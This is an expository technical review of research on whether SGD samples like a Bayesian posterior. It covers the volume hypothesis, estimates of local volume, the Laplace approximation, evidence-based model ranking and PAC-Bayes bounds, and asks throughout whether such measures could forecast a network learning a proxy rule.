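Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient training selects solutions as a Bayesian posterior would. They trained a network with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, using 10,000 training images, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They treated each possible set of 100 labels as a different function, which gives about 10³⁰ functions. They repeated the training a million times from different random initial weights and counted how often each function came up.

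The Bayesian estimate used a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a Bayesian neural network of infinite width. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under Bayesian sampling. For the functions that came up most often, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

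The researchers found similar correlations with other datasets, with convolutional and recurrent networks, and with Adam and other variants of SGD. They concluded that the architecture largely determines which functions training finds, and that the optimizer has a smaller effect.

This is strong evidence for the kind of task they studied, but a choice between two rules differs from it in an important way. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of individual images gave a good estimate of how often several went wrong together. Much of the agreement across hundreds of functions could therefore come from agreement about which of the 100 images are hard. By contrast, a network that learns a proxy fails at once on nearly all inputs where the proxy and the intended goal disagree. The experiment had no such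 inputs, so two rules that agree on every ordinary test image would have counted as a single function.

The comparison also relied on a model of infinitely wide networks. However, the method itself allows a test set made of discriminating inputs, and with one it would measure what a developer wants to know.

### Guess and check

Another way to avoid gradient descent is to guess the weights. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) drew all of a network's weights at random, and redrew them until the network classified every training example correctly. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the resulting network is an exact draw from the posterior, conditioned on fitting the data. This method can take many guesses. A classifier that flips coins would label all 32 examples in a two-class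 training set correctly about once in four billion tries.

Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training examples, from two classes of handwritten digits or small photographs. Their network had more than 10,000 weights, enough to fit the training examples and still get all 10,000 test examples wrong. The guessed networks were nonetheless about as accurate on the test examples as networks trained by SGD. The researchers explained this with the *volume hypothesis*: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that don't. If so, even a blind search will usually find a network that generalizes well, and gradient descent can find one without favoring such networks.

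Chiang and colleagues found that SGD-trained and guessed networks were similar only when they compared networks with similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. In slides on the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once such a network classifies the training examples correctly, its loss is tiny, so the gradients nearly vanish and SGD nearly stops. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6%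 for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the smaller starting weights standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guessing didn't change, because rescaling a whole layer of this network doesn't affect its classifications.

SGD finds weights that generalize better than most weights that fit the training data, so the weights it finds must occupy a small part of the volume of weights that fit. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network improved generalization under SGD but hardly affected it when weights were guessed at random until they fit, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. Deepening the network hurt generalization under both methods, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture.

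Alexander and colleagues proved that such a gap can exist. They studied matrix factorization, a simplified kind of network trained to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements of it. Many matrices fit the measurements exactly, so they scored each solution only on measurements that the training data do not constrain at all. For a broad class of these networks, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data as width grows, although earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well when it starts from small weights. In linear networks with suitably normalized weights, guess and check becomes perfect as depth grows.

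This is perhaps the work on the volume hypothesis closest to the problem of ambiguous training data, because its test covers only what the data leave undetermined. In the wide case, a forecast based on posterior volume would be badly wrong about what gradient descent learns.

### More data narrows the gap

By 2026 the experiments seemed to conflict. Peleg and Hein had found a clear advantage for SGD, but a group using methods from molecular physics had found that typical well-fitting weights often generalize as well as trained ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and the other group many more. They therefore took measurements at training set sizes in between.

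Guessing weights at random until some fit the training data would take far too long with 600 examples and ten classes. The experiment instead used a random walk through weight space that continually updates an estimate of how much of the space gives each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk avoids combinations it has visited often, which pushes it towards rare ones, such as networks that fit every training example. To make this feasible, the experiment restricted every weight to −1 or +1, and some runs still took more than 600 hours. The table gives the results for the smallest of three networks. "Typical fitting weights" means the most common test accuracy among weights that fit all the training data.

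| Dataset | Training examples | Typical fitting weights | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

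In all six combinations of network and dataset, the gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30, though it did not always shrink steadily. For a deeper network on digits, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate.

More training data narrow the gap in test accuracy between trained networks and random networks that fit the data, because they rule out more of the functions that generalize badly and leave the optimizer fewer to choose from. This is encouraging for ordinary accuracy, but it is less clear that more data help when two rules fit equally well. Data consistent with both the intended rule and a proxy never rule out either one. For example, with a million more CoinRun levels that have the coin at the right-hand end,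 both groups of networks could reach the same test accuracy on such levels, yet quite different proportions of each could follow "go right" rather than "get the coin".

Pakman and colleagues argue that "good solutions have more volume" is a poor basic explanation, because whether a function generalizes well depends on the test distribution as well as the training data. They prefer to say that architectures favour simple functions, which often generalize well.

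*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) examines volume more directly and reports that gradient descent is only modestly biased towards minima of larger volume. Some small-volume minima generalize better than the largest ones, but training rarely finds them.

### Measuring the volume around one network

The guessing experiments estimate the volume of weight space that fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a particular trained network, the anchor, that contains networks behaving almost as it does. A nearby network counts if the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predictions and the anchor's is within a limit, usually 0.01 nats.

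The region must be a *star domain*, meaning the straight line from the anchor to any point in the region stays inside it. The *local volume* is the probability that a random draw from the initialization distribution lands in the region. Correct labels aren't needed because the comparison is with the anchor's own predictions.

A star domain is convenient because its radius in every direction determines its volume. If r(u) is the distance from the anchor to the boundary in direction u, and there are n weights, the ordinary geometric volume is

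vol = c × average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions u

where c depends only on n. The obvious method is to pick random directions, find the boundary along each by repeated halving, and average the results. (The full method also weights points by the initialization distribution, because some directions never affect the network's behaviour and would make the geometric volume infinite.)

This method gives the right answer on average, but almost every run underestimates the volume by an enormous factor, because the method raises the radius to the power n, the number of weights. With a million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. The few longest directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost never includes them.

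An ellipsoid with a million axes, half of length 1 and half of length 100, shows how large the error can be. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of the lengths, which is 10. But a random direction points partly along every axis, and the short axes limit the distance to the surface to about 1.4. The naive estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 7 per dimension, or roughly 850,000 orders of magnitude in all. A few thousand more samples would barely reduce this error.

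Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by *importance sampling*. They stretch the random directions so that more of them point where the region is long, then divide each result by a factor that corrects for the uneven sampling. For a perfect ellipsoid, the right stretch gives the exact volume every time. For real networks, they approximate this stretch using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps, since gradients tend to be small in flat directions. The result is still most likely too low. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so the larger of two methods' estimates is almost certainly closer to the truth.

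The estimated local volume for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. As a description length, that is about 1.2 billion bits, slightly more than it takes to store 31 million weights at 32 bits each. The accuracy of these estimates is unknown, so the figure is more useful for comparing networks than as a probability.

Their most relevant comparison involves "poisoned" image classifiers. They trained networks of 3.4 million weights on small photographs, and gave some an extra incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned networks still fitted the ordinary training data, but they generalized worse and ended with smaller local volumes. The volumes differed even when the researchers measured them on clean training images, where poisoned and normal networks behaved alike. For much of training the poisoned network had the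 larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its accuracy on unseen images was also getting worse.

Local volume can therefore distinguish networks that look the same on the available data. But poisoning forces a network to learn something extra, and a small volume is a sign of that added complexity. A network may well learn a proxy like "go right" because it is simpler than the intended rule. If so, the network that learned the proxy would have the larger volume, and a developer who treated small volumes as the warning sign would not flag it.

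### Weaker versions of the volume hypothesis

The strong version of the hypothesis, in Scherlis and Belrose's terms, is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks. Even Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to visit all the regions it should, and SGD also distributes networks wrongly within a single region. If a bowl-shaped loss is ten times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, the posterior is about three times as wide in the shallow direction. By the time noiseless gradient descent has shrunk the distribution to 37% of its starting width in the shallow direction, it has shrunk it to 0.005% in the steep one, a ratio of about 8,000. Noise of equal strength in all directions could correct this, but in practice the noise is stronger in the steep directions.

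They find two weaker versions more plausible. One applies only between basins, where a basin is the set of weights from which training flows to a particular low-loss region. Training may distribute networks differently from the posterior inside each basin, but the number that end up in a basin's low-loss region is proportional to the basin's share of the initialization distribution. This is easy to believe, and for gradient descent without noise it is close to true by definition. However, local volume measures the size of the low-loss region rather than the basin, so a forecast must also assume that large low-loss regions have large basins.

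In the other version, the density ratio can matter, but the volume ratio matters more. If so, the volume ratio is enough to predict which rule training is more likely to produce, but not how much more likely. If the volume ratio favours the proxy by a factor of a million, the density ratio would have to favour the intended rule by more than a million to reverse the prediction. Nobody has measured the density ratio for a proxy and an intended rule in a large network. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of the *starting* weights that lead to a given behaviour, which would come very close to the probability that training produces it.

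The optimizer could also affect the density ratio. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam and similar methods, which rescale each weight's steps, partly undo the architecture's bias toward simple functions. This might explain why these methods often generalize worse than SGD. Mingard and colleagues' results for Adam suggest that the effect is modest on small image tasks.

### Training as slow diffusion

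*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) compares late training to water seeping through soil. It supplements the local learning coefficient (LLC) with a second number, the *spectral dimension*, which describes how fast SGD spreads into the space of good weights near a solution. A region can contain many good weights that training takes a very long time to reach.

Their main result needs several conditions: plain SGD with large batches and a small learning rate, a region where the LLC is roughly constant, and a steady state, in which the distribution of weights over many runs has stopped changing. The probability of weights w is then

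p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D)

where L(w) is the average training loss, γ sets the strength of the downhill pull, and D measures how freely the weights diffuse. The likelihood in the Bayesian posterior has the same form, exp(−nL(w)), where n is the number of training examples. SGD therefore behaves like a *tempered* posterior, one in which the loss counts for more or less than Bayes' rule prescribes. D depends on both the LLC and the spectral dimension, which is how reachability enters the formula. As a result, SGD can concentrate in some places more heavily than the posterior does, because it cannot reasonably reach the others.

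In the free energy formula, the fit term grows with the number of training examples, n, and eventually outweighs simplicity. In the SGD formula, γ/D takes the place of n, and there is no obvious reason for it to grow in proportion to the data if the learning rate and batch size stay fixed. If the free energy formula puts the switch from proxy to intended rule at, say, 250,000 examples, the switch may therefore happen at a different point in real training, or not at all.

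Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested whether SGD matches the Bayesian posterior by training a small network from 500 random starts to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of solutions with its share under approximate Bayesian sampling. SGD reached one cluster more often than the Bayesian sampler did, but correcting for tempering made the two distributions almost identical (KL divergence 0.009).

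That number makes the test look stronger than it is. The researchers chose the length scale in their correction by checking which values fitted best, and they started the Bayesian sampler from solutions SGD had already found. If the posterior put most of its weight in a region SGD never reaches, the sampler would probably have missed it too.

The theory doesn't cover some kinds of training. Under Adam, the optimizer usually used for language models, the weights can spread at different rates at different stages. In the researchers' experiments, the LLC predicted how far the weights moved under SGD but not under Adam. They also prove that no steady state exists if the weights keep drifting at a constant speed, even a slow one. With small batches, they saw sudden jumps in the weights and the LLC, which their equation doesn't describe. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*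 (2026) still treats it as an open question whether the geometry of singular solutions can explain how SGD moves among weights that fit the data almost perfectly.

### A proxy that training learns early

Reachability matters most when training finds the proxy first, which is probably common because networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Once a network follows the proxy, purely ambiguous data don't push it toward the intended rule, because its loss is already as low as that rule could make it. Only noise can move it, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker find that SGD spreads more slowly in regions with a large local volume. A large local volume also gives a simple proxy high evidence, so a proxy with high evidence can be hard for training to leave.

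A few discriminating examples may not be enough to change a network that settled on the proxy early in training. If one training example in 50,000 distinguishes the rules, as in the earlier calculation, and each step uses a batch of 256, such an example appears only about once every 195 steps. The network might still follow the proxy when training stops, even if the posterior overwhelmingly favours the intended rule by then. In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory, the steady state doesn't depend on the early stages of training, but they leave open how long SGD takes to reach it. Developers decide when to stop based on the loss or the budget, so training may end before then.

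Learning a proxy early doesn't always make the forecast wrong. If the proxy is both easier to find and larger in volume than the intended rule, evidence correctly predicts the proxy, even if the odds are off. The dangerous case is a proxy that is learned early but has less volume than the intended rule, or one whose posterior probability becomes low once there are enough examples to distinguish the two. Evidence would then predict the intended rule, but training could still produce the proxy.

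With a small network, a developer doesn't have to assume that gradient training selects solutions as a Bayesian posterior would. The developer can train the network from many random starts and count how often it learns each rule, using inputs on which the rules give different outputs. A hundred runs would show whether it learns the proxy nearly always, about half the time or hardly ever. Large language models are too expensive to train a hundred times, so forecasting from evidence what they will learn has to rely on the assumption, which researchers have tested mainly on small networks.

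## Studies that rank models by their evidence and test them on similar data

Researchers have also computed Bayesian evidence for networks that take too much compute to train thousands of times, though usually for a different purpose. They want to know which of several models will do best on new data from the training distribution. The models may differ in architecture, prior or *hyperparameters*, the settings that people choose before training. A typical study ranks the models by their evidence on the training data and compares that ranking with their accuracy on held-out test data.

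*Data-Efficient Motor Condition Monitoring with Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a practical use of such rankings, to choose among pre-trained networks for detecting faults in motors. The engineer runs the data through each network once, treats the outputs as fixed features, and computes the evidence for a linear model that predicts the labels from them. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the evidence has an exact formula, so the score takes little compute.

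### Testing a prior and judging a posterior

Lotfi and colleagues argue that evidence is the right tool for testing a fixed hypothesis but a poor one for another job. In the early twentieth century, for example, physicists could explain the irregularities in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, debris, a change to Newton's law or general relativity. General relativity is compatible with few orbits other than the observed one, so it gives that orbit a high probability and has the highest evidence.

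The other use of the evidence is to choose a model to train. A developer who does this will use the posterior, so what the prior would have predicted before training hardly matters. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that estimates the mean of noisy measurements. Suppose there are 100 measurements with a noise variance of 1, and the prior on the mean is a Gaussian centred near the true value. Raising the prior's variance from 100 to 10,000 divides the evidence by about ten, but changes the variance of the model's prediction for the next measurement by only about one part in a million. Lotfi and colleagues also construct a model with a narrow prior around the wrong value, which fits the data badly but has higher evidence than a model with a wide prior that fits them well.

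*On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) explains why the evidence is sensitive to the prior. *Cross-validation* holds out some of the examples, trains on the rest and scores the predictions for the held-out ones. The paper proves that the log evidence for n examples is the sum of n such scores, one for each number p of held-out examples from 1 to n. Each score is the average log probability per held-out example, taken over every possible way to hold out p examples. The last score, with p = n, uses no training data, so its predictions come from the prior alone. The tenth of the scores with the largest p use, on average, less than 5% of the data for training.

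In one example, 100 points come from a straight line plus noise, and the candidate models are a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. The table compares the log evidence with a score that counts only predictions made after training on at least 10% of the data. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Prior variance of slope and curvature | Evidence: constant | Evidence: line | Evidence: quadratic | Later score: constant | Later score: line | Later score: quadratic |
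|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 | −153.80 | −150.39 | −150.94 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 | −153.80 | −150.77 | −151.90 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

The prior on each coefficient is 100 times as wide in the third row as in the second, which lowers the log evidence by about ln 100 = 4.6 nats once for the line and twice for the quadratic. This puts the constant ahead of the true model by odds of about seven to one. The later score, which is the conditional marginal likelihood averaged over different orderings of the data, ranks the line first in every row.

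### Training speed

The log evidence adds up how well a model predicts each example after learning from the earlier ones, so it resembles the area under a learning curve. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) used this resemblance to estimate the log evidence. For each example, they train a linear model from a random start on all the earlier examples, then record its loss on that example. For linear models, gradient descent from a random start can produce an exact draw from the posterior, so the losses give a lower bound on the log evidence. Combining predictions from several runs tightens the bound.

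In one test, the data had 30 features, only the first 15 of them informative. One candidate model used the first feature, the next used the first two, and so on. The same model scored best under the estimators and the exact evidence. For ordinary networks, Lyle and colleagues replaced the sequence of posteriors with a single training run and added up the training losses. On small pictures of clothing, convolutional networks with a lower total also had a lower test loss, averaged over ten runs. Lyle and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the theory does not cover such networks.

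Lotfi and colleagues dispute the claim that models that train faster have higher evidence. In the example of estimating a mean, a model with a very wide prior is nearly indistinguishable from the other models after five measurements, but its evidence is lower because of its first prediction. The disagreement is partly about what "faster" means. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) defines training speed as the area under the curve, which makes the link to evidence true almost by definition. But two models can rank differently by the area under the curve than by its final height, and developers usually care about the final height.

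Lotfi and colleagues show how strongly the evidence can favour the worse model, using models that add up sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum with nine frequencies and compared a model that had all nine with one that had only three. The log evidence was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, or odds of about 65 billion to one for the model that fitted the true curve worse. The nine-frequency model predicts better from about 50 points onward, but its evidence doesn't become higher until nearly 300. The conditional marginal likelihood, computed after 85 points, favoured the nine-frequency model.

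When the researchers kept all nine frequencies but gave the higher ones narrower priors, matching how they had generated the data, the evidence was about as high as the small model's and the predictions were as good as the large model's. This suggests that the large model's evidence was lower mainly because of its wider priors, not its number of frequencies. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) makes the general point that evidence penalizes complexity as the prior defines it, which may have little to do with the task.

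### Underfitting and overfitting

People also tune a prior by choosing the settings that maximize the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues find that this can lead to either underfitting or overfitting.

Their examples use a Gaussian process, here a probability distribution over curves. Its *length scale* sets how far along a curve you go before its height changes much, so a long length scale means smooth curves. The researchers generated 100 datasets with a length scale of 4, then chose the length scale that maximized the evidence. The chosen value was too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points, so the curves were too smooth to follow the data. Using the conditional marginal likelihood instead led to nearly the same error. In a different Gaussian process, where the model assumed twice the true amount of noise, the evidence was highest at the setting that predicted test data worst.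 The conditional marginal likelihood matched the test results much better in that case.

To demonstrate overfitting, Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to set the centre of the prior. They generated 100 evenly spaced points and tuned the network's weights to maximize the evidence on the first 50. This moved the centre of the prior onto those 50 points. Beyond them, the model's predictions were wrong but very confident, whereas a standard Gaussian process was uncertain. In effect, the researchers had chosen a hypothesis after seeing the data and then given it credit for predicting them. The Occam factor doesn't prevent this overfitting because it doesn't depend on the centre of the prior.

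Tuning a prior to maximize the evidence may not move it away from a proxy. In CoinRun, a prior concentrated entirely on "go right" would give the correct moves in the training levels as high a probability as one concentrated on "get the coin", so the tuning could lead to either prior.

### The Laplace approximation and its failures

For most neural networks nobody can compute the evidence exactly, so a ranking depends on the approximation as well. The most common is the *Laplace approximation*. It starts from a trained network, with weights w*, and treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred there. The width of the Gaussian in each direction comes from the curvature of the log posterior at w*: the sharper the peak, the narrower the Gaussian. The estimate for a model with d weights is

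log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | w*) + log p(w*) + (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det Σ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the Gaussian. The first term measures fit, and the others together approximate the logarithm of the Occam factor.

A network's posterior has many peaks, which a Gaussian cannot capture because it has only one. Lotfi and colleagues show the effect of this mismatch in a model with a single weight w and a uniform prior between −α and α. The data are noisy measurements of sin(w) with a noise variance of 1. If 100 measurements average 0.5, the likelihood has two equally high peaks in every stretch of length 2π, because the sine function equals 0.5 twice in each stretch. Each peak has an effective width of about 0.29.

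With α = π, the prior covers two peaks, and the share of it that remains is about 2 × 0.29/6.28, or 0.092. With α = 10π, the prior is ten times as wide but covers 20 peaks, so the share is still 0.092. The Laplace approximation includes only one peak, so it gives 0.046 in the first case and 0.0046 in the second. Anyone choosing α by this estimate would prefer the narrower prior, although the true evidence is the same for both.

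The same thing happens on a huge scale in networks. Reordering the 100 neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives about 10¹⁵⁸ settings of the weights that compute the same function, and the approximation counts only one of them. When comparing two rules inside one network, this error cancels if both rules have equally many copies, but not if the network can implement the proxy in a thousand fundamentally different ways and the intended rule in only three.

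The Gaussian also describes a single peak poorly in a singular model. The Bayesian information criterion, a cruder estimate derived from the Gaussian, gives every solution the same penalty, (d/2) log n for d parameters and n examples, so two rules that fit equally well always get the same score.

For a model with a million weights, the full Laplace approximation would need a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, so researchers keep only part of it. The evidence estimate also heavily penalizes the number of weights. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) reports that predictions from the plain Laplace approximation severely underfit, and describes a version that replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights. The Laplace method remains popular, and *laplax* (2025), a software package for it, includes the evidence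 estimate as a tool for choosing hyperparameters.

*Variational inference* instead fits a simple distribution over weights, usually also a single Gaussian, to the posterior. The average log likelihood under this distribution, minus the distribution's divergence from the prior, is a lower bound on the log evidence. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that choosing hyperparameters by this bound introduces a bias whenever the simple distribution differs from the true posterior.

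That bias can be severe. *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2024) compares two versions of ResNet-50, an image network, trained on 1,000 photographs. One has a test accuracy of 87.3%, but the bound strongly favours the other, which is much less accurate. A follow-up, *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025), reports a similar case in which the favoured model has an accuracy of 28.6%. Both papers correct for this by multiplying the likelihood term by the number of weights divided by the number of examples. For a ResNet-50, this is like counting each photograph more than 20,000 times. The change selects much more accurate models, but the result no longer estimates the evidence for the actual dataset.

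Sampling avoids assuming a single Gaussian, but for a large network, averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior is as impractical as guess and check. More elaborate schemes move gradually from the prior to the posterior, but Lotfi and colleagues report that nobody has made them work for networks with millions of weights. The conditional marginal likelihood is easier to estimate by sampling because the draws come from a posterior that already reflects most of the data.

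### Ranking architectures

In 2021, Immer and colleagues proposed the Laplace estimate as a way to choose between trained networks. Lotfi and colleagues repeated that set-up with 25 architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The architectures included plain convolutional networks and residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers. Lotfi and colleagues measured test accuracy by averaging the predictions of 20 sets of weights drawn from the Laplace posterior.

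The result depended on the prior's *precision*, the reciprocal of its variance. With a precision of 100, which keeps the weights close to zero, architectures with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. As the precision fell, the correlation between evidence and accuracy turned negative, and it grew more negative down to the lowest precision tested. The accuracies hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the evidence barely correlated with the log likelihood of the test data, even with a precision of 100.

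The Occam factor may explain why. Lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 makes the prior about 316 times as wide, which lowers the log evidence by roughly 5.8 nats for every weight that the data determine well. If one network has 100,000 more such weights than another, its log evidence falls by an extra 580,000 nats. No plausible difference in fit could make up for that, so the ranking mostly reflects network size.

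Tuning the prior helped, but not reliably. When the researchers chose one precision for the whole network to maximize the evidence, the correlation was positive across all 25 architectures but negative among the convolutional ones. Using a separate precision for each layer improved the correlation. With too few adjustable settings, the correlation can stay negative, but adding too many risks the overfitting described above, and the theory of evidence doesn't specify how many to use.

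The amount of training data also mattered. Lotfi and colleagues trained six architectures, with 62,000 to 20 million weights, on between 250 and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The evidence correlated positively with performance when the training set was small and negatively when it was large. This fits the wave example, where the evidence favored the better model below 50 points and above 296, but not in between. With unlimited data, the evidence should identify the right model if it is among the candidates, but 45,000 images are apparently far too few.

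It is hard to say how much of the failure on real networks comes from the evidence itself and how much from the Laplace approximation. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the same failures appear in their wave and Gaussian-process experiments, where the calculation is exact. This is good reason to think the approximation isn't the only cause, though those models are tiny. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile many measures of generalization are, describes a more successful use of evidence, computed over functions instead of weights with the Gaussian process that matches an infinitely wide network. An error bound based on this quantity correctly rises when someone corrupts the labels, and orders three image datasets by difficulty. These results compare datasets under one architecture, so they don't conflict with a failure to rank architectures on one dataset.

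### What the conditional version repaired

Lotfi and colleagues computed the conditional marginal likelihood by training each network on 80% of the training data, using 5% to adjust the spread of the Laplace posterior, and measuring the probability of the remaining 15%. This measure correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low precision. It depends only on predictions, so it doesn't directly penalize the number of weights.

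The largest convolutional networks were exceptions. They were accurate but overconfident, so their few mistakes greatly reduced their likelihood. Rescaling their confidence brought them closer to the trend.

The conditional version was also useful for tuning networks that feed into a Gaussian process, especially with only a few hundred training examples. Two of these experiments tested models on data that differed from their training data. In one, models trained on handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection classified characters from another collection, EMNIST. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.3% with one type of model and from 75.1% to 76.0% with another, but fell slightly with a third. In the other, models estimated the angle of a head in photographs of new people. The error fell from 0.12 to 0.066, but the standard errors were 0.04 and 0.08. These are modest signs of robustness,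 and neither experiment tested whether a model had learned a proxy for the intended goal.

*On Bayesian Model Selection*, a 2024 ICLR blog post, questions whether the conditional marginal likelihood is any better than an ordinary validation loss, the average loss on held-out examples. The two differ in principle. Suppose two sets of weights are equally probable, and there are two held-out examples. The first set gives the examples probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the second gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Validation loss scores each example separately, so each has an average probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.25. The conditional marginal likelihood multiplies within each set of weights before averaging, which gives 0.09. It measures how well the model would predict the examples in sequence, learning from each one, but few developers use a trained network that way.

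The post's author also found that the code for the first version of the architecture experiments had computed a validation loss by mistake. After the correction, the conditional version still correlated positively with test accuracy, but the post argues that the mistaken measure had done even better. Lotfi and colleagues replied that validation loss did worse in their new comparison, but that comparison used single trained networks, whereas the mistaken measure had averaged predictions over 20 draws. Their final paper reports that the averaged validation loss and the conditional version do about equally well. The post also notes that, for the convolutional networks, the corrected values almost match the single-network validation loss, so the Laplace samples may have contributed little.

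Lotfi and colleagues also replied that the bug affected one panel of one figure, that most of their experiments are exact, and that they never meant to replace cross-validation. These points seem right. The criticism gives developers a reason to use a validation loss when they can, but it doesn't make the full marginal likelihood any more credible.

The post's experiment shows that full evidence, conditional evidence and validation loss can all mislead. It uses linear regression with 64 features, up to 500 training examples and three models, all wrong to some degree, with different priors and noise levels. The full evidence failed to identify the best-performing model. The conditional evidence, computed on the second half of the data given the first, identified it only after about 400 examples. Validation loss measures current performance, but a model that learns quickly at first may level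 off early, so validation loss can be a poor guide for someone who plans to collect more data.

### When the held-out data are ambiguous too

All these studies judge a measure by how well it predicts performance on data like the training data, which is no help when those data are ambiguous. Suppose that after the early examples a model's posterior gives probability q to the proxy and 1 − q to the intended rule. The conditional marginal likelihood is then

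p(late data | early data) = q × p(late data | proxy) + (1 − q) × p(late data | intended rule)

where both probabilities on the right are also conditional on the early data. If the two rules predict the late data equally well, q drops out, and the score doesn't depend on which rule the model favours. A validation loss has the same blind spot. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem: their setting leaves out inputs from other distributions, and if a dataset is biased, a method that improves ordinary generalization will tend to perpetuate the bias.

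A few discriminating examples in the held-out data would make some difference. With the earlier figures (a million examples, one in 50,000 discriminating, 5 nats lost by the proxy on each), a held-out fifth would contain about four discriminating examples. The intended rule would lead by 20 nats, although the accuracies would differ by only 0.002 percentage points. But if one architecture predicts the other held-out examples better by 0.001 nats each, that adds up to 200 nats and would hide the 20-nat lead.

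Conditioning discards useful information when comparing two rules inside one network. In the earlier case of a million examples, equal loss and a gap of 2 in local learning coefficient, the full evidence favours the proxy by 27.6 nats, or odds of about a trillion to one. Conditioning on the first 80% of the data subtracts the evidence accumulated by then, which leaves 2 × ln(1/0.8), or about 0.45 nats, and odds of about 1.6 to one. The early terms make the full evidence a bad guide to test accuracy, but they also contain nearly all of the difference in evidence between rules that fit equally well.

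The architecture experiments compared models of different sizes by their accuracy on images similar to their training data, so the negative correlations in those experiments don't settle whether evidence can predict that a model will learn a proxy. A direct test would train the same 25 architectures on images that fit two known rules, then use images that get different labels under the two rules to find out which rule each network had learned.

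## PAC-Bayes bounds and related measures when the test data change

The ranking studies tested whether evidence predicts accuracy on data like the training data. For such data, PAC-Bayes theory gives an upper bound on the error that holds with a stated probability. The ordinary bound no longer applies when the test data are unlike the training data. Researchers have tried to extend it to this case and have looked for other measures that still predict accuracy.

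### A standard bound

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomized predictor. For each input, it draws a network from a distribution ρ and outputs that network's label. People call ρ the posterior, although it can be any distribution over networks and the developer can choose it after seeing the data. The prior, π, must not depend on the data. One standard form comes from the computer scientist David McAllester, and Lotfi and colleagues compare its complexity term with the one in the marginal likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ,

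R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

- R(ρ) is the predictor's expected error on new examples from the training distribution.
- R̂(ρ) is its average error on the n training examples.
- KL(ρ‖π) is the divergence of ρ from the prior, the average of ln[ρ(h)/π(h)] over networks h drawn from ρ. It is zero if ρ equals the prior, and it grows as ρ concentrates on networks that the prior makes improbable.
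- δ is the risk of an unrepresentative training sample for which the bound fails, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05.

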